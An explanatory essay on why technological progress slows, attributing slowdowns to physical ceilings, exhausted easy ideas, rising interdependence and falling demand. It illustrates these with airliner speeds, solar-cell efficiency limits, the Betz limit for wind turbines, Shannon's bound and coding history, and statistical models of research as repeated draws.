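# Why technological progress slows: physical ceilings, used-up ideas, rising complexity and falling demand

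## What it means for progress to slow

Technological progress is improvement in the means people use to do a job, such as a lamp that gives more light from the same electricity, a wheat variety that yields more grain per hectare, or a chip that holds more transistors. Many technologies improve quickly for some decades, then improve slowly or stop. Economists, engineers and management scholars have studied such slowdowns since at least the 1970s, and most of their explanations fall into four groups. Performance may be close to a physical limit. Researchers may have already found the easy ideas. The technology may have become so interconnected that any change takes a lot of work. Buyers may no longer want to pay for further improvement.

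All four explanations sound plausible for why airliners stopped getting faster. According to AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?*, the Ford Tri-Motor doubled cruising speed a little over twenty years after the Wright brothers, the Douglas DC-3 doubled it again, and the big piston-engined airliners built after the Second World War nearly doubled it once more. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, added almost 50 percent and passed 500 miles per hour. Speed then stayed about the same for some 45 years. MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, posted in 2009, puts the Boeing 707 of the 1960s at 525 knots and the airliners of 2009 at 480 to 510, so if anything they had become slower.

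One explanation is that air resistance rises steeply as an aircraft nears the speed of sound. Mark Drela, the aeronautics professor who answers the question for MIT, says the main issue is fuel, because flying faster burns more of it per passenger-mile. Higher speeds were still physically possible, since Concorde carried passengers at just over twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. Another possible explanation is that the ideas ran out, since gains were already shrinking before the plateau and engineers could replace the propeller with the jet only once.

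Another possible explanation lies in the design of the aircraft. Newer engines send up to 93 percent of their air around the turbine instead of through it, and run most efficiently at lower flight speeds than older engines did. Builders therefore favoured somewhat slower aircraft, whose wings can sweep back less and so be smaller, lighter and cheaper. To make such an aircraft faster, a designer would have to rework the engine, wing and structure together.

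Airlines' choice between two Boeing designs is unusually direct evidence of weak demand for speed. Around 2001 Boeing proposed the Sonic Cruiser, a jet that would have saved about three hours on a transpacific flight. According to Flight International, Boeing also offered a design with the same technology that flew at normal speed and cost 15 to 20 percent less to operate. Airlines picked the cheaper aircraft, and Boeing shelved the Sonic Cruiser in December 2002. The Seattle Times' *Boeing to scrap Sonic Cruiser in shift from faster to cheaper* (2002) describes airlines struggling to avert bankruptcy, so their choice may be weaker evidence of what passengers would pay for speed in a good year.

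Laws can also slow progress. A supersonic aircraft drags a loud shock wave over the ground, and many countries banned such flights over their land. Physics causes the shock wave, but the bans slow aircraft by closing routes, which makes speed less valuable to airlines. The United States has had its ban since 1973. On 2 July 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed replacing it with a limit on the pressure of the sonic boom at ground level, according to The National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026). If that rule takes effect, demand for fast aircraft could rise without any change in the physics.

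Stated generally, the four causes are these:

- A physical ceiling is a bound on performance that follows from physical or mathematical law under stated assumptions, and progress slows as the best achieved performance comes close to it.
- Fishing-out is the fall in research productivity (the improvement that a unit of research effort yields) that comes from finding the easier ideas first.
- Rising interdependence is growth in the number of other parts that must change when one part of a design changes, so that each improvement takes more work.
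- Shrinking demand is a fall in what further improvement is worth to buyers or funders, which cuts research effort.

### The two factors behind the pace

Whether a technology has slowed depends on how people measure its performance. Aviation has stalled in cruising speed but not by other measures. The transport-geography text *Commercial Aircrafts* describes the main contemporary gains as gains in range and fuel consumption. It also calculates that, at ten flying hours a day, a Boeing 707 could deliver 240 percent more passenger-kilometres in a year than the propeller-driven Douglas DC-7, and a Boeing 747 another 250 percent more than the 707. Competition can also change the measure. In an example from *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012), makers of cathode-ray computer monitors competed mainly on resolution until flat screens offered compactness.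 The paper argues that an older technology that has to compete on a new quality improves more slowly on the old one.

Once the measure is fixed, the pace of improvement splits into two factors:

pace of improvement = research effort × research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), bases its analysis on this identity. Let *A* be the performance measure, Δ*A* its gain over a year, and *S* research effort. Research productivity is then (Δ*A*/*A*) ÷ *S*, the percentage gain per unit of effort. Because research productivity is defined by this division, the identity holds for any data and cannot by itself explain a slowdown. It is useful because a slowdown must involve a fall in research effort, research productivity or both, and researchers can check which fell.

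Research effort means the people and money that go into improving a technology. Bloom and colleagues measure it by dividing research spending, including equipment and materials, by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Dividing by the wage matters because salaries rise as an economy grows. Without this adjustment, a laboratory whose staff were as inventive as ever would seem to become less productive every year. The adjustment also roughly accounts for differences in talent, since less able researchers tend to earn less and so count for less.

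Progress in a technology can therefore slow per year, per researcher or per dollar, and it can slow on one of these measures without slowing on the others. The invented company below starts with 100 researchers, each paid $100,000 a year. Each later row changes that starting point.

| Invented case | Researchers | Budget | Gain per year | Gain per 100 researchers | Gain per $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
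| Starting point | 100 | $10 million | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Salaries double | 100 | $20 million | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Research gets harder, company hires | 200 | $20 million | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Research gets harder, company does not hire | 100 | $10 million | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Buyers lose interest, company cuts staff | 50 | $5 million | 5% | 10% | 10% |

When salaries double, progress costs more even though the technology hasn't changed. When research gets harder and the company hires to compensate, customers notice nothing, because the product improves as fast as before. Something similar happened with computer chips, whose density kept doubling about every two years while the research effort behind it rose eighteenfold, as Bloom and colleagues estimate. The last two rows show the same 5 percent a year for different reasons. Gains per researcher and per dollar distinguish the two cases, because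 both measures halve when research gets harder but stay the same when buyers lose interest and the company cuts staff.

Shrinking demand reduces research effort, while the other causes reduce research productivity. Near a physical ceiling, even a successful project adds little because little improvement remains possible. As ideas are fished out, researchers have to try more candidates, or learn more, to find each one that works. As interdependence rises, an idea may still be easy to find, but putting it into practice means redesigning everything it affects.

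The division is less clear in practice. Bloom and colleagues consider that researchers may duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the flow of ideas. As a check, they assume that output grows with the three-quarter power of effort. On that assumption, the company that halves its staff would improve by about 6 percent a year instead of 5, and its gain per 100 researchers would rise from 10 percent to about 12. Shrinking demand would then make research look more productive. Low research productivity can also reduce research effort, since funders who see poor returns may cut their budgets.

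A more misleading problem arises when research spending shifts to a different goal without shrinking. When airlines chose the cheaper Boeing, engineers kept working, but on reducing operating costs. An analyst who compared all aeronautical research spending with cruising speed would conclude that effort was strong and research productivity was close to zero, and might well blame physics for a decision that customers made. The identity has to count only the effort aimed at the chosen performance measure, which is often the hardest number to obtain.

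Measuring progress in percentages also assumes that steady progress means exponential growth. Suppose a team of constant size raises a lamp's output by 10 lumens per watt every year. That is a 20 percent gain when the lamp gives 50 lumens per watt and a 10 percent gain when it gives 100, so measured research productivity halves even though the yearly improvement is the same. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The convention does little harm for income or chip density, where steady percentage growth is the natural yardstick, but it guarantees an eventual decline in measured research productivity for a quantity such as energy efficiency, which cannot exceed 100 percent.

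### The S-curve

Management scholars usually draw a technology's performance over its life as an S-curve that rises slowly, then fast, then flattens out. The consultant Richard Foster popularised the idea in 1986, and *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) summarises his reasoning. In the early years researchers are learning and running into dead ends, so effort produces little measurable gain. They then exploit what they have learned, and performance climbs steeply. Eventually they use up the improvement that this knowledge allowed, or reach limits set by physics or the product's architecture, and the return on effort falls.

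That last stage already mixes several causes, and other writers have added more. Sood and colleagues collect the competing accounts of why old technologies mature. Foster suggests that maturity may be innate to each technology. The economist Devendra Sahal traced it to limits of scale or to the complexity of the system, and Lee Fleming to the exhaustion of useful new combinations of existing parts. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis held that people may abandon a technology once others do. These accounts roughly match the physical ceiling, rising interdependence, fishing-out and shrinking demand. All of them predict a curve that flattens at the top, so the flattening is not evidence for any one of them in particular.

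The horizontal axis of a progress curve is more informative than its shape. Foster's argument concerns performance plotted against effort, but many published curves, including those that Sood and colleagues discuss, plot performance against time. Falling demand flattens a curve plotted against time because less research gets done each year. It need not flatten a curve plotted against cumulative research effort, where the yearly points just sit closer together. If performance flattens against both time and effort, this suggests that research productivity has fallen, but it does not show whether a ceiling, fishing-out or interdependence is responsible.

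Even the S-curve is less regular than textbooks suggest. Sood and colleagues gathered performance records for 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, printers and car batteries. They held back the last five years of each record and tested which of several models predicted those years best. A model in which performance jumps and then stays flat did better than the smooth curves. Some of these steps may come from the data, which track the best product on sale and so change only when a company launches a better one. Sood and colleagues mention production constraints, regulation and agreements between competitors as reasons for flat years. These explanations are a reason for caution about the stepped pattern, and they also mean that a flat stretch is not necessarily a ceiling. According to Sood and Tellis, gas-discharge lamps stagnated for many years and fell behind arc-discharge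 lamps, until a substantial improvement after almost twenty years put them ahead again.

Gans and colleagues go further and argue that strategy, not physics, limits long-run performance. Their main example compares two electric-car companies that chose lithium-ion batteries in the late 2000s. Better Place took the batteries largely as they were and built stations where drivers could swap them; it sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013. Tesla began with an expensive sports car and kept working on the battery, and between 2010 and 2018 the cost of lithium-ion batteries fell by 90 percent. The comparison is good evidence that a company can plateau early on a technology that still has plenty of room to improve. It doesn't establish the stronger claim, because lithium-ion batteries were far from their physical ceiling and the claim also covers technologies close to theirs.

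### Why the cause matters

Any forecast of what a more capable designer could achieve depends on why progress has slowed. The designer might be a person, a team or an AI system that searches faster, selects better, holds more knowledge or forms new concepts. Near a physical ceiling, the remaining gain has a known maximum whoever does the designing. For example, a motor that turns 90 percent of its electricity into motion can deliver at most one-ninth more from the same supply. When the easier ideas have been used up, there is no such maximum, and the forecast depends on how many ideas remain and how hard they are to find. When progress slows because a system's parts depend on one another, a designer who can keep track of many parts at once may be able to overcome the problem, although somebody still has to build and test the altered system.

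Shrinking demand calls for a different kind of forecast because it slows progress through a lack of money, not ability. Boeing offered a faster aircraft in 2001 but lacked customers for it. Better engineers would have changed that only by making fast flight cheap enough for airlines to want it.

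## Physical ceilings, and what each one limits

A physical ceiling is a value that performance cannot exceed if certain conditions hold. Designers can sometimes build a device that does not meet those conditions, so anyone who uses a ceiling to forecast a technology has to know the conditions as well as the value.

A filament lamp shines because electricity heats a tungsten wire. Tungsten melts at about 3,400 °C, and even a wire close to melting gives off most of its energy as invisible infrared, so filament lamps cannot give much more than 50 lumens per watt. This is a method bound, a ceiling on one way of doing a job. Ordinary LED lamps, which make light without a hot wire, give about twice as much light per watt. A function bound is a ceiling on the job itself, whatever the method. The human eye is most sensitive to green light, and a perfect green lamp would give 683 lumens per watt.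 A perfect white lamp would give less because it must also produce red and blue light, to which the eye is less sensitive, so even a function bound depends on how people define the job.

If a technology slows near a method bound, a new method may speed it up again, but near a function bound people can gain only by changing the job or improving something else, such as the price.

### Solar cells

A solar cell is a slice of semiconductor, a material in which light can free electrons and so drive a current. Light comes in packets of energy called photons, and a photon frees an electron only if it carries at least a minimum energy, the band gap. The band gap differs between materials and is measured in electronvolts (eV). The simplest cells have one band gap and one junction, a boundary that pushes the freed electrons in one direction.

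In 1961 William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser calculated the most electricity that a single-junction solar cell can deliver. Photons with less energy than the band gap pass through without freeing an electron. A photon with more energy frees one electron, and the surplus becomes heat. In a material with a band gap of 1.34 eV, for example, a 1 eV photon yields nothing, while a 2 eV photon yields one electron and wastes 0.66 eV. Some freed electrons also fall back and emit a photon, a process called radiative recombination that no light-absorbing material can avoid. This emission keeps the cell's voltage below the level that the band gap alone would allow. The calculation uses a principle called detailed balance, which *The Shockley-Queisser limit for nanostructured solar cells* (2014) describes as equating the light entering and leaving a cell when no current flows.

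Electrical power is current times voltage, and a wider band gap raises the voltage but frees fewer electrons, so the best gap is a compromise. According to *Compositional and Interface Engineering of Hybrid Metal Halide Perovskite Thin Films* (2024), Shockley and Queisser estimated an efficiency of 30 percent at a gap of 1.1 eV, treating the sun as a glowing body at 6,000 kelvin. With the spectrum that laboratories now use as standard sunlight, the maximum is 33.7 percent at 1.34 eV. A similar calculation in *Theoretical Limits of Photovoltaics Efficiency and Possible Improvements* (2014) gives 33.3 percent at 1.14 eV. The physics is undisputed, and the figures differ because the calculations use different solar spectra and slightly different models.

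Silicon, the material in nearly all commercial cells, has a lower ceiling. Its band gap of about 1.12 eV is close to ideal, but it absorbs light weakly, so cells have to be fairly thick. In thick silicon, many electrons fall back without emitting light and pass their energy to another electron, which loses it as heat. Using purer silicon does not remove this loss, called Auger recombination. Live in the Future's *Perovskite Solar Cells Broke 12 Records in Five Months* (2026) puts silicon's theoretical maximum at 29.4 percent. Solarserver's *Photovoltaik* (2026) reports a claim by the Chinese manufacturer LONGi that a cell with 28.29 percent efficiency has reached 96.2 percent of the limit, which implies the same maximum.

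That cell holds the latest certified silicon record. The Institute for Solar Energy Research in Hamelin, Germany, verified it in September 2026, and it was LONGi's third record of the year, according to PV Tech's *LONGi unveils HIBC solar cell with 28.29% conversion efficiency*. A perfect silicon cell would deliver only 3.9 percent more electricity from the same sunlight (29.4 ÷ 28.29 = 1.039). In May 2024 the record was 27.3 percent, as pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2024) reported, so engineers have closed nearly half of the gap to the ceiling in 28 months without slowing noticeably. At the same pace they would reach the ceiling in under three years, so progress has to slow soon whatever LONGi spends on research.

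Designers can get past 33.7 percent by dropping one of the conditions behind it, most simply the single junction. In a tandem cell, a top layer with a wide band gap absorbs the high-energy photons and lets the rest through to a second layer with a narrower gap, so less of the photons' energy is wasted. The top layer can be a perovskite, one of a family of crystalline materials that engineers can adjust to different band gaps. pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026) gives a ceiling of up to 43 percent for perovskite on silicon. Adding more junctions raises the ceiling further, to about 68 percent in ordinary sunlight with an unlimited number.

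LONGi also holds the tandem record, at 35.5 percent, which the European Solar Test Installation certified in July 2026. The company's tandem had reached 33.9 percent in November 2023, according to PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell* (2026). That was already above the ceiling for any single-junction cell in ordinary sunlight. A perfect tandem would reach about 43 percent and deliver about 21 percent more electricity than the record cell. The record has risen by about 0.6 points a year since 2023, and at that pace it would take some twelve years to reach the ceiling. Tandem cells have far more room to improve than silicon cells but are not improving much faster, so something other than the ceiling must be limiting their progress.

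Other designs drop other conditions that the limit assumes. *Theoretical Limits of Photovoltaics Efficiency* lists hot-carrier cells, which would collect electrons before their surplus energy turns into heat, and carrier multiplication, in which one energetic photon frees more than one electron. Some claims to have beaten the limit rest on a less obvious change of conditions. After suggestions that the geometry of a cell made of tiny wires could let it exceed the Shockley-Queisser limit, *The Shockley-Queisser limit for nanostructured solar cells* calculated a maximum of 42 percent for a nanostructured cell with one junction. That is more than a flat cell can reach in plain sunlight, but no more than a flat cell can reach under a lens that concentrates the light. The nanostructure concentrates light as a lens does, and Shockley and Queisser's argument already covers concentrated light.

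All of these are method bounds. The second law of thermodynamics sets a function bound, which applies to any device that turns heat from a hot source into work. If the sun is at 6,000 kelvin and the surroundings are at 300, no device can convert more than 1 − 300/6,000, or 95 percent, of the energy in sunlight into work. Engineers are unlikely to get close to that figure, but it matters for forecasts, because someone who knows only that silicon is at 96 percent of its limit could easily conclude that solar power has almost finished improving.

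### Wind turbines

The German physicist Albert Betz showed around 1920 that a wind turbine can take at most 16/27, or 59.3 percent, of the energy in the wind that would cross the area its blades sweep. The turbine takes energy by slowing the air. If it stopped the air completely, no more could get through, and if it hardly slowed the air, it would take almost no energy. The best design slows the air by an amount between these extremes.

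The calculation needs little more than this. Let the wind arrive at speed *v* and leave at *b* × *v*, where *b* is a fraction. Each kilogram of air gives up a share 1 − *b*² of its energy, because energy of motion depends on the square of speed. A momentum argument shows that air crosses the rotor at the average of the two speeds, so the amount that gets through is (1 + *b*)/2 of what would cross the same area with no turbine there. The share of the energy captured is the product:

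share captured = ½ (1 + *b*)(1 − *b*²)

This is largest when the air leaves at one-third of its original speed. The share is then ½ × 4/3 × 8/9 = 16/27.

The calculation does not depend on the number, shape or material of the blades, so better blades cannot exceed the limit. Good modern rotors capture a little under half of the energy at their most favourable wind speed, and perfect ones would capture about a quarter more. The power of a single turbine has no such ceiling, because a larger rotor catches more wind. A wind of 10 metres per second carries about 610 watts through each square metre. A perfect rotor, capturing 59.3 percent of that, would produce 2.9 megawatts if it were 100 metres across and 11.4 megawatts if it were 200 metres across. Doubling the diameter quadruples the area, but it requires heavier blades and a stronger tower. A taller tower also helps, since wind is usually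 faster higher up and its power grows with the cube of its speed.

Betz's argument also assumes a rotor in open air. A duct around the rotor can draw in air from a wider area, and the blades may then capture more than 59.3 percent of the energy that would otherwise have passed through the circle they sweep. Much of this advantage disappears when the calculation uses the area of the duct's opening instead.

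For wind, the bound limits the energy captured per unit of swept area, but not the size of the turbine. Electricity buyers care about cost, and builders have lowered it largely by making turbines bigger.

### Error-correcting codes

In coding theory, people mistook one slowdown for the end of the technology, but a later one came at a real ceiling. Any signal picks up noise in transit, so an error-correcting code adds extra digits that let the receiver repair the damage. A crude code sends every digit three times and the receiver takes the majority value, which works but triples the length of the message.

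In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proved how much better a code could be. For a channel with bandwidth *W* (the range of frequencies it can carry, in hertz) and the kind of random noise that a radio receiver produces, reliable communication is possible only at a rate *R*, in bits per second, that satisfies

*R* < *W* log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

A channel of one million hertz whose signal is 15 times as strong as the noise can carry up to four million bits per second. No code can do better on that channel, so this is a function bound. Shannon also proved that codes can come as close to this limit as anyone likes, since a long enough code picked at random will almost certainly work. But such a code is hard to decode. The obvious method compares the received signal with every possible message, and a block of only 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible messages. Engineers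 therefore knew the limit from the start but had no practical way to approach it.

Costello and Forney (2006) recount the history of the next half-century in *Channel Coding*, measuring the gap to the bound in decibels (dB). A gap of *g* dB means that the transmitter uses 10^(*g*/10) times the minimum power needed, so 3 dB is about double. The table converts their main figures.

| Scheme | Gap to the bound | Extra transmitter power | Signals the bound allows |
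|---|---|---|---|
| No coding | 7.8 dB | about 500% | any |
| NASA standard code, 1970s | 2.5 dB | 78% | any |
| Turbo code, 1993 | 0.7 dB | 17% | any |
| Turbo code, 1993 | 0.5 dB | 12% | two levels only |
| Low-density parity-check code, 2001, simulated | 0.04 dB | 0.9% | two levels only |
| Low-density parity-check code, 2001, in theory | 0.0045 dB | 0.1% | two levels only |

During the 1950s and 1960s most researchers used algebra to build codes. They chose the permitted sequences of digits so that any two differed in as many places as possible, which guarantees that the receiver can correct a certain number of errors. In Costello and Forney's calculations, three classic short codes of this kind save only 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 dB of power, whereas a perfect code with unlimited bandwidth would save about 11.2 dB. One reason is that the decoders first rounded every received digit to a 0 or a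 1, so a faint, doubtful 1 counted as much as a clear one. Discarding that information loses 2 to 3 dB.

At a workshop in St. Petersburg, Florida, in April 1971, Ned Weldon gave what colleagues came to call the "coding is dead" talk. He argued that coding theorists had become a small, inbred group out of touch with reality, and illustrated the point with a slide of rats that psychologists had kept penned up together. No written record seems to survive, and the story rests on a column that the engineer Bob Lucky wrote some twenty years later. Irwin Jacobs, who went on to lead a successful coding company, stood up in the back row, held up an integrated circuit and said it was the future of coding.

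Costello and Forney suggest that Weldon had really seen algebraic coding reach diminishing returns. Anyone at the workshop could have calculated from Shannon's formula that the bound was still a long way off. During the 1970s NASA adopted a scheme that combined an algebraic code with a convolutional code, in which every transmitted digit depends on several neighbouring digits of the message. In the first stage of decoding, the receiver kept its information about which digits were doubtful. The combination came within 2.5 dB of the bound.

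Then in 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes at a conference in Geneva. Their transmitter encodes the message twice with a simple code, scrambling the order of the bits before the second encoding. The receiver has two decoders, one for each version. Each decoder estimates how likely every bit is to be a 1 and passes on only the new information, so that the other does not get its own earlier estimates back as fresh evidence. After several rounds the estimates settle. The codes came within 0.7 dB of the bound, with a decoder about as complex as NASA's. Many coding researchers assumed the inventors had made a 3 dB mistake, but other laboratories confirmed the result within a year.

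The codes that came closest to the bound, low-density parity-check codes, were older than the 1971 workshop. Robert Gallager had invented them in his doctoral thesis by 1962. Each check requires a small group of digits to add up to an even number, and the decoder passes probabilities between digits and checks. The circuits of the 1960s could not run the decoder for codes of a useful size, and researchers forgot the codes for some thirty years. David MacKay and Daniel Spielman separately rediscovered them shortly after turbo codes appeared. Other researchers then found that the codes work better when some digits take part in many more checks than others.

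Chung, Forney and colleagues (2001), in *On the design of low-density parity-check codes*, turned this finding into a design method. They calculated how much noise an extremely long code with a given pattern of checks could tolerate and still decode without error, then adjusted the pattern to raise that limit. Their best design came within 0.0045 dB of the bound, as calculated for a code of unlimited length. In a simulation with blocks of ten million bits, a somewhat simpler code came within 0.04 dB while making about one error per million bits. At 10,000 bits per second, a block that long would take about 17 minutes to arrive, so engineers who need quick replies use shorter codes and accept a larger gap. Costello and Forney (2006) describe a gap of 1 dB as routine, which means using about 26 percent more power than the minimum.

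According to their abstract, Chung and colleagues used the bound for a transmitter that sends only two signal levels, one for 0 and one for 1. At the code's rate, a transmitter that could use any level would need about 0.2 dB less power, based on the two figures that Costello and Forney give for the turbo code. The record code is almost exactly at a method bound but still uses roughly 5 percent more power than the function bound requires.

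There was much more room for improvement in 1971 than after 2001. In 1971 the classic algebraic codes still needed several times the minimum power, and researchers lacked a practical way to do better. They were short of computing power as well as ideas, since Gallager's codes already existed but took too much computation to run. Costello and Forney estimate that circuits in 2006 were about a million times faster than in 1971. They find it harder to explain why specialists kept ignoring Gallager's work into the 1990s, when circuits were largely fast enough to run his codes. After 2001, on the channel that Chung and colleagues studied, no new idea or faster computer could cut the power needed by as much as 1 percent, as long as transmitters used only two signal levels. Forney co-wrote both the 2001 paper and the history with Costello, so he had some stake in calling the problem solved, but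 anyone can check the arithmetic.

Shannon's bound applies to a given channel, and engineers have often gained more by changing the channel than by improving the code. Telephone modems using the V.34 standard, introduced in 1994, eventually sent 33,600 bits per second. Based on Costello and Forney's figures, V.34 was roughly 3.7 dB short of the bound, so a perfect code would have added only about 4,000 bits per second. In 1998 the V.90 standard let users send data directly over the digital lines that by then formed the core of the telephone network, which raised modem speeds to as much as 56,000 bits per second without any error-correcting code.

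### How announced limits have fared

Engineers have also repeatedly announced limits for computer chips. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014), a review in *Nature*, discusses many of them.

Manufacturers print circuits on silicon with light, and according to the Abbe diffraction limit a lens cannot focus light to a spot much smaller than its wavelength. With the best lenses the spot is the wavelength divided by 2.8, or about 69 nanometres for the industry's 193-nanometre lasers. Chipmakers nevertheless used these lasers for the 45-nanometre generation of chips and eventually the 14-nanometre one. The names of recent generations exaggerate how small the features are, but the features did shrink well below 69 nanometres. Engineers distorted the patterns on the masks so that the blurred image came out right, and later they printed a layer in several passes. Markov comments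 that "some limits are formulated to be broken", but Abbe's formula still holds for a single focused spot. It does not set the smallest feature that the whole process can print.

Transistors ran into a similar obstacle when the insulating layer that controls the current became only a few atoms thick and current leaked through it. Instead of thinning it further, designers wrapped a thicker layer around a raised fin of silicon, which Markov estimates let transistors keep shrinking for several more generations. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer derived a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and an experiment confirmed it in 2012. The minimum does not apply to circuits that never erase information. Researchers have built superconducting circuits of this kind that use less energy than Landauer's minimum, although they do not seem to work at large sizes. Ordinary computers use far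 more than the minimum.

Other forecasts were too optimistic. The semiconductor industry's roadmap at first predicted processors running at 10 gigahertz by the 45-nanometre generation, but those chips ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. A faster clock makes a chip hotter, and in 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor because cooling it had become too awkward. Processor makers have since spread the work over several slower cores. A separate 2004 roadmap forecast quantum computers with 50 physical quantum bits by 2012. Markov blames this optimism on forecasters who counted on solutions that had not yet been developed and overlooked important limits.

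Markov picked his examples to make a point, so they cannot show what percentage of announced limits hold. In the cases above, the physical law held every time, but the practical limits people drew from it often failed because engineers changed something the law did not cover. The limit on clock speed lasted because heat has to leave through the chip's surface, and no designer found a cheap way around that. Before relying on an announced limit, a forecaster can list its conditions and ask which of them a designer could change and at what cost. Designers can clearly change the number of junctions in a solar cell. They can also change the number of levels in a two-level transmitter, but the gain is only about 5 percent.

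Markov also suggests that when a new technology keeps running into engineering trouble, this may be a sign of a limiting law that researchers have yet to identify. It is therefore risky to assume that a technology can keep improving because it has no known ceiling.

### What can still improve at a ceiling

A ceiling applies to one performance measure, and most products have several that matter. LONGi's record silicon cell is within 4 percent of its limit, but the silicon cells most people buy average 22 to 24 percent efficiency, according to a statement by the manufacturer Oxford PV in PV Tech's *Oxford PV posts 28.6% efficiency on commercial perovskite-silicon tandem cell*. Raising a 23 percent cell to the present record would yield 23 percent more electricity from the same area without any new science. The obstacles are the cost and difficulty of mass-producing the better cell.

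Durability matters even more for tandem cells. Manufacturers usually guarantee silicon modules for 25 to 30 years, while perovskite tends to break down faster in moisture, oxygen and heat. Ecoblog's *Celle solari tandem perovskite silicio* (2026) points out that no manufacturer has yet used independent long-term data to show that a commercial tandem lasts as long as silicon. Much of the research is therefore about lifetime. Xinhua's *Solar cell developed by China sets world efficiency record* (2026) describes a tandem of perovskite and an organic material that kept 90 percent of its efficiency after 625 hours, or 26 days, of continuous light. The researchers used an additive that stops two ingredients of the perovskite from separating. A module with 30 percent efficiency that failed after 10 years would produce half as much electricity over its life as one with 24 percent efficiency that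 lasted 25. For a buyer, an extra decade of life could easily be worth more than an increase in efficiency from 35.5 to 43 percent.

The same Chinese team hopes to sell its cell for satellites and wearable electronics, where weight and flexibility matter more than a percentage point or two of efficiency. Wind turbine builders can cut the cost of blades, towers and repairs without bringing their rotors any closer to the Betz limit.

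Coding researchers have shifted their effort from saving transmitter power to reducing complexity, the amount of computation a decoder needs for each bit. Costello and Forney describe a family of codes by Li Ping and Keying Wu that performs almost identically to turbo codes of the same length with about a tenth of the complexity. A simpler decoder fits on a smaller, cheaper chip that drains a phone's battery more slowly. Reliability can also improve. Turbo codes have an error floor, a low error rate below which extra transmitter power barely helps, because a few pairs of permitted sequences are too similar. Researchers have lowered the floor by scrambling the bits more carefully, but Costello and Forney expect that turbo codes will always have one.

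## When the easy ideas have been used up

Some technologies, such as perovskite-silicon solar cells, improve slowly even though they are far from any physical ceiling. One possible explanation is fishing-out, in which each new improvement takes more work because researchers have already found the easier ones.

Economists have defined "easy" more exactly by describing research as a search. In their models, researchers explore an idea pool, the set of possible improvements they can reach from present knowledge. They try one design after another, and most are no better than what people already use.

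### Research as a series of draws

The approach grew out of the history of sugarcane breeding. Growers plant cane from cuttings, which are genetic copies of the parent, so varieties hardly changed until breeders learned to make the plant flower and set seed. From 1880 a research station in Barbados raised seedlings from random crosses and kept the best. It released ten commercially important varieties between 1902 and 1912 but only one between 1914 and 1928. Between 1928 and 1939 it produced one more and three minor ones.

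Evenson and Kislev's *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976) turned this history into a model. Each trial draws a design at random from a probability distribution over levels of performance. Farmers or manufacturers adopt the new design only if it beats the best one so far, so a design that would have been a major improvement twenty years earlier may now go unused.

The chance of success follows from simple counting. After 100 trials from the same distribution, each of the 100 designs is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one is the best is 1 in 100. In general, the *n*th trial sets a record with probability 1/*n*. As Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, shows, this is true whatever the shape of the distribution, provided that two designs never tie. The expected number of records in *n* trials is therefore

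1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

which comes to 2.9 for 10 trials, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000. Researchers can expect about 2.3 improvements from trials 11 to 100, and they need all the trials from 101 to 1,000 to get about 2.3 more.

In this model, records become rarer because each one raises the standard the next has to beat. This happens even though the researchers never become less able, and even if their budget stays the same.

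### Three kinds of pool

The shape of the distribution affects how large records are, but not how often they occur. The table shows the average best result from three distributions.

| Distribution of designs | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Average effect of a new record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999 | closes half the remaining gap to 1 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 | adds 1 to the old best |
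| Pareto with exponent 2 | 5.7 | 17.7 | 56 | doubles the old best |

In the uniform pool, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely and none is higher. In the exponential pool, the chance that a draw exceeds *x* is e^(−*x*), so a design better than 10 turns up about once in 22,000 draws. In the Pareto pool, where the lowest value is 1, that chance is 1/*x*², so a design better than 10 turns up once in 100 draws and one better than 100 once in 10,000.

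Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves a theorem that gives the pattern for almost any distribution. After a large number *n* of draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/*n*, apart from some random variation. Setting the chance of exceeding the best value *z* equal to 1/*n* gives:

- for the uniform pool, 1 − *z* = 1/*n*, so *z* = 1 − 1/*n*
- for the exponential pool, e^(−*z*) = 1/*n*, so *z* = ln *n*
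- for the Pareto pool, 1/*z*² = 1/*n*, so *z* = √*n*

The averages in the table follow these formulas but are higher for the exponential pool and much higher for the Pareto pool, where a few extremely lucky searches raise the average to about 1.77 × √*n*.

The uniform pool has a ceiling of 1. Ten times as many trials cut the gap between the best result and the ceiling to about a tenth, and after 1,000 trials a researcher has reached 99.9 percent of it. The exponential pool has no ceiling, but fishing-out is still severe, since ten times as many trials always add about 2.3 to the best result, whether it is 5 or 50. In the Pareto pool, ten times as many trials multiply the best result by 3.2.

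These differences matter most when research effort grows. Suppose the total number of trials increases tenfold every 40 years, or about 6 percent a year. Progress in the uniform pool soon becomes imperceptible. In the exponential pool, performance rises by 2.3 every 40 years, which is a shrinking percentage of the level already reached. In the Pareto pool, it grows by about 2.9 percent a year for as long as the number of trials keeps growing. Exponential growth in search can sustain exponential progress if the pool is rich enough.

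Even in the Pareto pool, though, research productivity falls, because doubling performance requires quadrupling the total number of trials. If a laboratory ran the same number of trials every year, performance would be growing by about 1 percent a year after 50 years and by half a percent after 100.

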